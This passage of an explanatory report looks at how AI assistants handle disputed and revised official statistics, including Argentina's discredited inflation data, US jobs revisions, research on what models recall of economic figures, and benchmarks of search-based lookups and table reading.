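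The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official index in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). He collected online prices from a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his indices roughly matched official inflation. In Argentina, the inflation rate he measured was nearly three times the official one. Supermarket prices are only part of a consumer price index, but that was true in all five countries, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so large only in Argentina.

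In February 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for failing to correct its inflation and GDP data, its first such censure of a member. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the price index. INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, now advises users to treat its series from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations.

A new dispute began in February 2026, when the government postponed INDEC's plan to replace a price basket based on a 2004–05 household survey with one based on a 2017–18 survey. The government said it wanted to bring inflation down first, and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. The postponement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, because a government with an interest in low inflation figures was deciding when to change the method. But using an old basket openly is very different from inventing prices. An assistant asked about Argentine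 inflation in early 2026 should give the official figure and, if the user asks how reliable it is, explain that the basket is about twenty years old.

### Five tests of a disputed figure

An assistant can ask the same five questions about each dispute:

| Question | UK | Turkey | US | Greece, after 2010 | Argentina, 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could alter the figure? | No sign of interference | The president can replace the institute's head | Not the commissioner, who sees it once it is locked | ELSTAT, subject to European checks | Officials the government had installed |
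| Is the method published? | Yes, with warnings | Yes, but item prices are missing | Yes | Yes, under EU rules | Not in enough detail to reproduce it |
| Do independent data track it? | Only partly comparable | ENAG's rate is much higher | Tax records are close | European institutions validated it | No |
| What did auditors or regulators find? | Lower quality | Nothing that settles the gap | Targets met, leaks confirmed | Figures upheld | Inaccurate data |
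| Does the accuser name a mechanism? | Yes, falling response | Partly | No | Only the missing board vote | Yes, the replacement of staff |

No single question settles whether a disputed figure is honest and sound. A published method doesn't help much if nobody can see the prices that go into it, and a head of government who could interfere may never have done so. Comparing the figure with independent data is usually the most informative check, but only if those data are good.

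A small calculation shows why Cavallo's other four countries matter. Suppose one disputed price index in twenty is false. Suppose also that an outside index would show much higher inflation in 80% of cases where the official index is false, and in 4% of cases where it is honest but the outside index is flawed. Finding such a gap raises the probability of falsification from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04)

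or about 51%. If the same outside method has matched official figures in four other countries, a flaw in it becomes a less likely explanation. Lowering the 4% to 0.5% raises the result to about 89%. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why ENAG's estimate alone is weaker evidence than Cavallo's.

An accusation alone is usually weak evidence that an official figure is false, because a politician embarrassed by a figure may call it false whether it is or not. If the accuser describes how somebody changed the figure, the assistant has something to check.

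Reputation is a poor substitute for these tests. Greek figures became reliable years before their reputation recovered, and INDEC's figures for 2012 deserve far less trust than its figures for 2017. A model trained on thousands of articles about past scandals may treat a country's current figures as unreliable for no good reason, and may accept a rich country's figures too readily.

### Defer or weigh the evidence?

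One position is that an assistant should defer to an official figure unless a competent body, such as a regulator or the IMF, has rejected it. This rule makes the assistant predictable and stops it from auditing a statistical agency based on a few web pages. It also protects against campaigns to discredit a figure, because people who distrust a figure often write far more about it than people who don't. The alternative is to weigh the evidence, even when it contradicts official bodies.

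For the UK, both positions lead to the same answer, since the warning is also official. They also agree about US job figures, provided that "official" means the statistical agency. The president is an official too, so an assistant that deferred to the government in general would have no way to choose between the president and the agency. For Greece, deferring works only if the assistant recognises that European statisticians were competent to judge the deficit, and that the criminal court ruled on a board vote, not on the deficit.

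An assistant that deferred to official figures would have repeated Argentina's false ones without comment for six years, from when they began in 2007 until the IMF censured the country in 2013. It would also give Turkey's official figure of 30.08% as though nobody had a serious reason to doubt it.

Weighing the evidence is therefore better, but an assistant should start with a strong presumption in favour of agencies that publish their methods and revisions. It should also need less evidence to mention a dispute than to replace the official figure. The Turkish dispute is serious enough to mention, but the evidence doesn't justify giving 44.57% as the true rate. In Argentina, the removal of staff in 2007 justified a warning, and by 2011 Cavallo's data were strong enough for an assistant to say that inflation was far higher than reported. An assistant needn't mention the US accusation in an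 ordinary answer about job growth unless somebody asks about it.

The main objection is that a model may weigh evidence badly, or weigh it differently depending on who benefits from the answer. Developers can test for this bias by changing the names and parties in a dispute, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the model's conclusion changes.

### What developers and the US government ask for

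Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is close to the second position. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic also asks for balance where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly.

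OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, says they should take an objective point of view, rely on reliable sources for factual matters, acknowledge legitimate disagreement, and express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. This guidance works well for the US job figures but helps less with Argentina in 2010, when the usual reliable source was itself disputed and the model would have had to decide for itself which other sources to trust.

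A US executive order of July 2025 set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's answers. A White House budget office memo in December 2025 told agencies how to write both principles into contracts.

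Those principles don't make a president's statement about job figures authoritative. An accusation without evidence is not reliable information, so it doesn't create the kind of contradiction that calls for uncertainty. But the White House was a party to the dispute and sets the terms on which companies sell to the government. A cautious company might train its model to call the matter unresolved to avoid trouble, which would be a worse answer under the government's own first principle.

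### False balance and undue deference

*False balance* means presenting two claims as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. "Trump says the job numbers were rigged, while critics disagree" is accurate, but a reader would think that nobody had been able to check the claim. *Undue deference* is the opposite mistake of repeating an official claim despite strong evidence against it.

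If a user asks whether the Bureau rigged the 2025 job numbers, an assistant could answer:

"There's no evidence that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rigged its jobs figures. The Bureau cut its estimates of job growth for May and June 2025 by a combined 258,000, and President Trump accused the commissioner of rigging them. A former commissioner appointed by Trump said she couldn't have, because staff lock the figures before the commissioner sees them. Later data lowered the June figure further. The White House was right that recent revisions had been large and that staff had released some data improperly in 2024."

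The last sentence matters because an answer that rejected the whole White House case would also be inaccurate, and a user who knew about the leaks could easily dismiss the rest of the answer.

For Argentina, an assistant that treated the official and private estimates as two equally respectable views would be misleading. If a user asks what inflation was in 2012, it could say:

"Inflation was probably about 25%. The official figure was 10.8%, but Argentina's inflation data from 2007 to 2015 are unreliable, and the IMF censured the country over them in 2013. The 25% is an average of private estimates, so the exact rate is uncertain."

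A user calculating what an Argentine inflation-linked bond actually paid that year would still need the official index.

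## What do language models remember of figures that were revised?

An assistant often answers using only what its model retained from training. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. It can often reproduce a number that appeared many times in that text, although it keeps no table of official statistics. Revised figures are harder to reproduce because the text contains several numbers for the same month or quarter.

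Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, measured how well this works for US data. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from June 2024, without web search. They asked for quarterly values of four series going back to the 1940s, told the model to reason step by step and commit to one number, and averaged ten answers to each question. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, measured against the fully revised data:

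| Series | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Annual CPI inflation | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth, annualised | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth, annualised | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model was accurate about unemployment and, from the 1990s on, about inflation. It did much worse on GDP and industrial production, where it followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

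The series themselves explain part of this contrast. Unemployment and annual inflation move slowly, so a model with only a rough idea of each year would still score well. Agencies also revise them little, as Agyekum and Obese found, so most texts give the same number. Quarterly GDP growth fluctuates sharply, and annualising enlarges errors just as it enlarges revisions. Without annualising, the error of 1.07 points for the 2010s would be only about 0.27 points, but users see the annualised rate.

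### Mixing first prints with revised values

Crane and colleagues asked for GDP growth in two ways, once for the fully revised value and once for the first print. For 1980 to 2019, they then modelled the answers as a weighted average of the two published numbers:

answer = w × revised value + (1 − w) × first print

With perfect recall, w would be 1 when they asked for the revised value and 0 when they asked for the first print. The estimates were far from both:

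| Question | Weight on revised value | Weight on first print |
|---|---|---|
| What is the fully revised value? | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| What was the first print? | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Suppose an agency first published growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 4.0%. On average, the model would answer about 3.2% (0.59 × 4.0 + 0.41 × 2.0) if asked for the revised value and about 2.7% if asked for the original, neither of which the agency published.

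The two answers are also too close together, differing by 0.5 points when the revision was 2.0 points. The gap between the answers is about a quarter (0.59 − 0.34) of the true revision, whatever its size, so a user who asked this model for both figures and subtracted one from the other would think that GDP revisions were much smaller than they are.

The weights describe averages, so the regression can't distinguish a model that gives 3.2% every time from one that gives 4.0% in six answers out of ten and 2.0% in the other four. In the second case, each user sees a real published figure, but often the wrong one.

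Mixing the two figures also explains only part of the model's error. Adding the first print to a regression on the revised value raised the share of variation explained from 71% to 74%, and the weighted average still differed from the model's answers by about 1.4 points. A version whose weights don't have to add up to one fits better, with weights of 0.52 and 0.34 plus a constant of 0.82. In the example, it would predict about 3.6%, which is closer to the revised value only because the model's answers tended to be too high.

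Crane and colleagues attribute the mixing to training text that carries no clear date. The US job gain for September 2026 shows how this could happen. Articles gave it as 29,000 in October, 60,000 in November and 3,000 in December. If a future model trains on a copy of the November article that has lost its date, nothing in the words "60,000 jobs in September" marks the figure as out of date. Training then makes all three numbers more likely as answers.

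First prints also get more news coverage than revisions, which may be why the model's typical error for the 2010s was 0.55 points for first prints and 1.07 points for revised values. In the 1980s and 1990s, before most news was online, it did slightly better on revised values. The recent pattern is a problem for an assistant because most users need the latest value, which this model recalled less well for recent years.

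### Close to the knowledge cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 it was April 2024. Over the preceding year, the errors roughly doubled for most of the four series, though there were few quarters to measure. Crane and colleagues suggest this happened because developers had less time to collect text about those months. News articles appear within hours of a release, but books and academic papers that repeat the figure take months or years to appear.

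Later revisions may add to the GDP errors. The researchers compared the model's answers with data published in 2025, and a model can't reproduce revisions made after its training ended. Unemployment and inflation revisions are too small to explain much of the increase in errors for those series.

The researchers asked the model for values up to 2027 and told it always to give an estimate. For dates after its cutoff, it gave forecasts that followed a fairly smooth path. Its written reasoning showed that these were forecasts, but a user who saw only the final number could not tell.

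*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports a similar limit in a newer model, gpt-6-luna. The researchers showed it economic snapshots of 147 months with the dates removed and asked it to name each month. It named the exact month 81% of the time and was more than a month off for only two, August and September 2026, which lie at the edge of its training data. Its stated confidence averaged 98%, so it was a poor guide to whether the exact month was right. Recognising a month from several figures is also easier than stating each figure from memory.

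An AI agent can keep using an outdated value even when it has access to newer data. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents with web search estimated US indicators every hour before each official release. The best agent, GPT-5, was about as accurate overall as the consensus of professional forecasters. But Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model, kept its unemployment estimate at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The smaller Qwen3-80B kept its estimate of annual inflation for March 2026 at 2.6% to 2.7%, although rising energy prices pushed the official figure to 3.3%. The paper describes the 3.9% as a stale anchor and doesn't trace its origin, but it was most likely left over from training.

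### Memory of years and of single quarters

Some researchers have found much better recall than the Federal Reserve study did. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found a model often reproduced economic and financial values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Crane and colleagues think differences between models or prompts may explain the gap.

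A model can guess a past figure well without remembering it, so its memory is easy to overestimate. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first published figure for US GDP growth was above 2%. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so random guessing should score 0.5. They also tested models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which could not have read about later outcomes. Some of these still scored up to 0.64, because strong quarters cluster in certain periods and a general impression of a period helps.

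Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them clearly beat the main comparison model, which had no access to the outcomes and scored 0.48, so they remembered something, apparently which years had strong growth. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared quarters within the same year, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. Too few years contained both strong and weak quarters to show whether the models remembered individual quarters.

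This fits the Federal Reserve result, in which Claude tracked the business cycle but missed quarterly swings. The seven models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the leading assistants of 2026 probably remember more.

### Answering as of a past date

To answer a question about a past decision from memory, a model would need to identify which figures had been published by then and exclude everything that came later.

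Crane and colleagues tested the first ability with 13 monthly US indicators. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, they asked which month's figure was the latest available at 5 p.m., repeating each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure was not yet out. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the combined share was higher because the errors fell on different days.

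Many of the mistakes were understandable. The US jobs report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, so the model placed the report for December 2014 on 2 January 2015, but it came out on 9 January. The model more often made the opposite error, naming an old figure when a newer one was available. The researchers then told the model to name the newer month whenever it was at least 51% sure. This improved the answers about construction spending but worsened those about CPI, because the model named more figures that were not yet out.

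The Federal Reserve study also contains some evidence that models have trouble ignoring what they know about later periods. The researchers asked the model for the first published figure for GDP growth in a quarter and told it not to use data for later quarters. In data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the model's answer was on average about 0.16 percentage points higher when growth in the following quarter beat professional forecasts by one percentage point. This result depends on adjusting for growth in recent quarters and for the forecasts. A simpler test showed no effect, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

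In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found stronger evidence in three newer open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave each model US interest rates, growth and inflation for a real date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same numbers but a date in 2030. In both prompts, they told the model to ignore anything it knew from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should produce the same range of forecasts both times, because it would not use any knowledge of what was happening on either date.

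None of the models passed. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. All three models mostly treated these numbers as the start of a recession when they carried the real date, but gave more weight to the risk of inflation when they were dated 2030. In a similar test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3 was given data for August 2008 and cited the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009, which had barely begun in August.

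A date might also affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to memory. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month of the invented date. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for such effects and found them usually too small to explain the differences.

An assistant told to "answer as of 30 July 2025" may therefore still use later figures, so it should take the number from a revision archive. Even if the number is right, later events may influence the assistant's account of what officials expected at the time, so it should base that account on documents from that date.

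### Statistics that few people write about

Studies of US data test the figures that models are most likely to remember, because thousands of articles repeat each American jobs or inflation figure. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested figures that get far less coverage. Native speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, with answers from official sources. The team asked eight models each question in those four languages and English, and about Nigeria, the UK and the US, which gave 1,500 answers per model.

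No model scored above 31% on the Nigerian statistics in any language. The questions were not too hard, since the three strongest models scored 66% to 79% when asked the same questions in English about the UK and the US. Language was not the main obstacle either, since letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two points.

Afolabi and colleagues then wrote English questions about all 54 African countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It correctly answered 95.8% of the questions on culture and 97.7% of those on politics, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. Numbers are harder to recall than names, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, somebody who tested the model only on capitals and presidents would wrongly conclude that it could be trusted on birth rates too.

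The researchers suspect that the format of the data causes the low scores. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly ordinary prose. They also argue that outdated training data can't explain the low scores, because models scored 9.2% on questions about the 2006 census, no better than on questions about 2024. But only three of the Nigerian questions draw on that census, so this is weak evidence.

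Official sources disagree on some indicators in the 54-country test. For example, the World Bank's database and national survey reports give different fertility rates. The researchers treated one source as correct for each indicator across all countries, which makes scores comparable but means that a model could lose a point for giving another official figure. This probably accounts for only a small part of the 74% of statistics answers marked wrong, because the grader had a list of acceptable alternatives for each question.

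### What memory is good enough for

An assistant can use its memory to check a figure's order of magnitude. If a search result puts US unemployment at 41%, the assistant can suspect a missing decimal point, but it shouldn't reject 4.3% because it remembers 3.9%. For slow-moving, widely reported series, it can also give a rounded historical figure, such as "about 5%", and say that it comes from memory.

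Models also seem to remember facts about statistics better than the statistics themselves. In NaijaFacts, models scored 59.8% on questions about how the statistical system works, such as what an abbreviation means, but 8.6% on questions based on Nigeria's 2024 health survey. In the Federal Reserve study, Claude's reasoning showed some awareness that early US releases reported gross national product instead of GDP. So an assistant can probably remember that agencies revise GDP and payroll figures heavily, and use this to decide when to look up the current value. This evidence is indirect, since neither study tested whether models know which series change after publication.

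An assistant should not rely on memory for an exact quarterly growth rate, the size of a revision, or any figure from the year before its training cutoff. Memory is also a poor basis for calling a figure "the latest" and for almost any statistic about a country with little coverage.

Newer models may mix vintages less than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. None of the 2026 studies repeats the GDP regression on a current model, so the weights of 0.59 and 0.41 may no longer apply. But even a model that perfectly remembered every figure published up to 5 December 2026 would give 3,000 for September's job gain after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it in February 2027.

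An assistant that can't search can still give the part of the answer that revisions are unlikely to change. Asked how fast US GDP grew in the third quarter of 2014, it could write, "Growth was strong, well above the usual 2% or 3% a year. I'm answering from memory, and the official figure has changed since it first came out. If you need the exact rate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis has it."

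## What goes wrong when a model looks the figure up?

An assistant that searches can still give the wrong figure. Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 how many jobs the US added in September. The assistant has to decide to search and write a sensible query, and the search tool has to return a page with the latest figure, 3,000. Other results will probably give 29,000 or 60,000, so the assistant must choose among them. It may then have to find the right cell in a table that covers several months, with and without seasonal adjustment. An error at any of these stages may produce a number that the Bureau of Labor Statistics did publish, so the user will have trouble noticing the mistake.

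### How often lookups succeed

In 2025 a group within the UK's Market Research Society asked several chatbots and search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, about UK GDP in 1973, expecting few websites to have data that old. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, most of the systems answered wrongly or refused, and only one matched the Office for National Statistics at the first attempt. A single question can't show how often chatbots fail. Some of the wrong answers may have been older official estimates, because statisticians revise historical GDP too.

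In *AI Is Becoming a Go-To for Data Questions* (2026), Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, tested models on a wider range of questions about US education and jobs data. The models often explained terms well and could describe where to find data, but they did much worse when asked for a specific number, such as enrolment at one school or the earnings of one programme's graduates. Official statisticians have run such tests since at least 2024, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis did one. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT: The Dangers of Asking AI About Statistics* (2026) describes an IMF test in which ChatGPT's accuracy was 17% across separate conversations and 14% after the testers loaded the publication containing the answers.

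The most detailed evidence comes from *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks. Its 133 questions concern the US Treasury Bulletin, which began in 1939. The collection has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Many questions require several figures and a calculation. Under the main score, a numerical answer is correct only if it matches exactly.

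Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored under 5% from memory and under 12% with web search. The web scores partly reflect the set-up, because Claude used up its text allowance before answering on about 80% of the questions. When the researchers ran the models as agents with a full set of tools and gave them the bulletins, Claude scored 48.1%, GPT-5.4 36.1% and Gemini 18.1%, an average of 34.1%.

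People find these questions hard too. Three people who had helped write the benchmark tried 30 questions from a larger version that also has easier ones. They averaged 34.6% with the same instruction to use the latest revised value, while the three agents averaged 50% and took about half as long.

OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 50% in May 2026, the best result at the time. OpenAI also reports 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4, but going from the earlier 63.9% wrong to 50% wrong is a reduction of only about 22%, so the 46% may come from a different set-up. Companies have since released stronger models, which probably score higher.

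### Changes nobody asked about

An assistant won't find a revision if it doesn't check for one. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested whether AI agents check for recent changes that a user hasn't mentioned. They chose deaths and departures from office that happened after each model's knowledge cutoff and wrote two questions about each event.

One question asked about the change directly, such as whether the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. The other asked for something that depended on the answer, such as suggestions for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. An agent failed the indirect question if it recommended Hoare. To make sure that leaving the person out wasn't luck, the researchers kept only questions on which the agent had recommended that person every time with its search tool switched off.

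When asked directly, agents using high reasoning effort were right about deaths at least 96.5% of the time in nearly all set-ups. They did much worse on the indirect questions. The table shows the median drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for agents using their own search tools:

| Type of change | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Departure from office | 18.7 | 15.0 |

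Phukan and colleagues gave every model the same search tool. In 13 of 15 configurations, more than three-quarters of the failures on questions about deaths happened because the agent never checked. GPT-5.4 at low effort ran no search on 58.5% of these questions. At high effort it searched on 97.5% of them and did better than every other model.

The study didn't test statistics, but people often ask for work that relies on an old figure. Someone might ask for a speech about the strong job market of June 2025 and mention the 147,000 jobs added that month. The US now appears to have lost jobs that month, but the user hasn't asked whether the number still stands, and an assistant that only improves the wording will leave it in the speech.

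Phukan and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller for officeholders because officeholders change routinely, so models are more likely to check. The same might be true of official figures, which also change routinely. But when a user asks for a speech and includes a precise number from a government agency, little in the request suggests that the number has changed. The researchers measured these drops on cases they had selected because the agent would fail without searching, so the drops would be smaller across ordinary requests.

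An assistant can reduce this risk by looking up any official figure it is about to put in a document, even if the user supplied it. In a long text, it only needs to check the figures that support the argument and come from series with large revisions, such as payrolls.

### Finding out where a search failed

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the stage at which a search went wrong. The method, part of a set of tools called TREK, needs the correct answer and the documents that support it. When a model answers wrongly, the researchers run two tests.

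The *retrieval test* checks whether the search results contained those documents or others with the same information. If not, another language model examines the queries. The failure happened before retrieval if the queries were for the wrong thing, and during retrieval if they were sensible but the search tool returned nothing useful.

In the *post-retrieval test*, researchers first give the model only the supporting documents. If the model still answers wrongly, it has trouble interpreting them. If it answers correctly, the researchers put the other search results back and ask again. If the answer is now wrong, the other results distracted the model.

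Suppose an assistant reports 60,000 jobs for September 2026. If it had searched for "September jobs report", it might have found only the release published that month, which covers August, and the query would be at fault. If it says 3,000 when shown only the December release but 60,000 when November's articles are added, the articles distracted it. The two tests run separately, so a single wrong answer can reveal problems both in how the assistant searches and in how it reads the results.

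Human checkers agreed closely with the method's verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

Hu and colleagues applied the method to 144 questions about changing facts, drawn from three existing collections. GPT-5.4 did best, with 48.6% from memory and 70.1% with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with 64.6%. Both models erred mainly in reasoning after retrieval. They had usually found the necessary information, but conflicting documents led them to the wrong answer.

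These scores probably understate how well the models handle everyday questions, because the largest of the three collections contains questions that their writers refined until leading models failed. The topics are also general, including sport and politics, so the balance between stages could differ for official statistics. For instance, an old scanned table may be harder to read than a news article.

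Search quality still matters, but a better search tool helps only a model that can use the results. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its own, while Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, scored about the same with two different tools.

### Why the newest page can be wrong

When pages give conflicting figures, a model can choose the newest page, which works if every wrong page is old. Hu and colleagues found that the wrong pages in two earlier test collections were nearly always old, so a model could do well without reading carefully. They built a harder test with several kinds of misleading page.

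Some of the pages had a different scope. For a question about the whole world, a newer page might answer the same question for the United States only. Other pages carried old claims under a new date, as happens when a website republishes an article. The researchers also used a language model to write pages with plausible false claims. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the supporting documents each time and varied what else it saw:

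| Other pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages with a different scope | 55.6% |
| The same, plus republished and false claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The amount of extra text was similar in each case, so the drop came from the kind of page the model received. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points, which suggests the model had relied partly on the dates.

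A recent page can give an outdated official figure. A blog post dated 5 December 2026 can still repeat November's 60,000 because its writer copied the number from an older article. A new official page can also describe something other than the figure being looked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 page on the preliminary benchmark revision, for example, is newer than the published job count for March but doesn't replace it.

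Even two new articles about the same release can disagree. Nigerian reports, for example, disagreed about whether inflation had risen or fallen in December 2025, and a model could not have told from their publication dates which was right.

An assistant should therefore go by the date a figure was released, not the date of the page that quotes it. It can look for the release the figure came from and check whether the agency has published a later one. If an article doesn't say where its figure came from, the agency's own table is a safer source.

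Asking a model to judge each document before answering has mixed results. With the republished and false claims included and web addresses visible, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6%. With only outdated pages and pages of a different scope, the mixture most like a normal search for a statistic, it lowered the score slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%. When false claims were present, it lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 34.8% to 19.8%. Larger models might benefit more, but Hu and colleagues left them out of this part of the study because of the cost.

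### Stopping at the first plausible figure

A model can also miss a revision because it stops searching too soon. The Treasury Bulletin often prints a preliminary value and replaces it in a later issue. For example, the September 2013 issue has a table called "Liabilities to Foreigners" with values for March, May and June 2013, and the December issue gives revised values for all three. An agent that opens only the September issue finds the right table and months but no sign that the numbers have changed.

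Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that agents frequently accepted the first plausible value, even when told to use the most recently published one. When forced to check for revisions, the agents searched repeatedly, and the results filled up the limited amount of text they could work with. They then lost track of figures they had already confirmed and used approximations when they ran out of steps.

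Researchers still give agents explicit instructions about this. *Muted Distillation* (2026), a November study that uses the same bulletins, tells the agent to prefer the latest revision and adds, "Do not rely on the first matching value you encounter." It makes an exception for questions that specify a date or document, including those with a past as-of date.

An agent looking for revisions should probably limit its search. It could check the next few issues, where the same months are most likely to appear again, and tell the user which issue its figure comes from. If the agency keeps a current database of the series, checking that first would be quicker.

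### Which sources models believe

When two sources disagree, an assistant should usually give more weight to the more reliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using questions with numerical answers. Some of the questions came from the World Bank's development indicators, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984.

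The researchers first asked a model for its answer, then told it that a named news site gave a particular figure and asked what it thought now. The figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and the site was one of 132 that varied in popularity and reliability. The study covered 13 models, up to GPT-5, and nearly 670,000 trials.

A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more when the site is more reliable. The models did this barely more often than chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

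The researchers also measured whether a claim would improve the model's answer. If P is the model's first answer, T is the truth and C is the claim, the improvement is

I = |P − T| − |C − T|

Suppose the true value is 40 and a model's first answer is 30. Adopting a claimed value of 40 would reduce the model's error by 10, while adopting a claimed value of 80 would increase it by 30. A good judge of evidence would move further in response to the first claim. The models moved about as far whether adopting a claim would reduce their error or increase it. Newer and larger models did better on this measure, but they were no better at weighing sources.

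The test is quite artificial. The models saw an assertion with no supporting evidence, and they couldn't search. A good newspaper isn't necessarily an authority on Angolan schools in 1984, so a model that gives little weight to the newspaper's name may not be making a serious mistake. The study also compared news sites only with each other, not with statistical agencies.

Hu and colleagues found that models reacted much more strongly to source names. When they swapped the web addresses of correct pages with those of misleading ones, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. But some of their misleading pages had addresses that are easy to distrust, such as totally-real-news.info. Models may be able to spot absurd sources like these and still be unable to rank two ordinary ones.

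For official figures, an assistant more often has to choose between an agency's table and a popular website that quotes it. If popularity influences the choice, the assistant could prefer a well-known site's outdated number to the agency's current one. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that it helped to ask a model to rate a source's reliability before updating its answer. They also found that models used outside information worst on the question sets they knew least about. This is a problem for statistics from countries with little news coverage, because models seldom remember those figures and most need to look them up.

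### Reading the table

An agent that has found the right document can still misread it. Treasury Bulletin tables have several levels of headings, units that change over the years, and many footnotes. The issues before 1996 are scans of printed pages. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by giving agents either the original PDFs or text that software had already extracted. They also compared agents that had to search the whole collection with agents that received the correct pages. Averaging the scores of the three agents gives:

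| | Original PDFs | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the whole collection | 34.1% | 46.6% |
| Agent receives the correct pages | 51.6% | 59.6% |

When agents worked from the original PDFs, giving them the correct pages raised the average by 17.5 points. Part of this gain probably comes from avoiding missed revisions, because the agent no longer has to work out which issue has the latest value. When agents had to search for themselves, extracted text raised the average by 12.5 points. Databricks sells the software that extracted the text, so it has an interest in showing that extraction matters, but it published the benchmark for others to use.

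When agents use the PDFs, they fail 40–50% of the time, which the researchers attribute to extraction errors such as misread digits and misaligned columns. Better text recovered only 12.5 points, so many of those questions must also have been difficult for other reasons, or the extracted text must still have contained errors. The software did get the values for July 1941 and May 1942 wrong in a table from the February 1950 issue.

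Even with the correct pages and extracted text, the agents failed on about 40% of the questions. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula. Agents also took values from the wrong row or column, and people made similar mistakes. On a question about total interest-bearing public debt, a typical human error was to use the figure for public debt securities, a slightly different total.

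Misreadings also make revisions harder to recognise. If two issues appear to give different values for the same month, the Treasury may have revised the figure or the software may have misread a digit. An agent that always prefers the later value will sometimes replace a correct number with a misread one. Before reporting a revision from a scanned table, the agent should look at the original page and check that the entries add up to the printed total.

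## How can statistical databases tell a machine about revisions and breaks?

An assistant can often avoid scanned tables and news articles by requesting a figure from an agency's database. Many agencies offer an *API* (application programming interface), through which a program requests a series by its code and receives the values in a fixed format. The agency can attach a status code to each value to mark it as provisional, estimated or the first after a break. An assistant that reads these status codes could give many of the necessary warnings without searching for a press release.

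### Codes for provisional values and breaks

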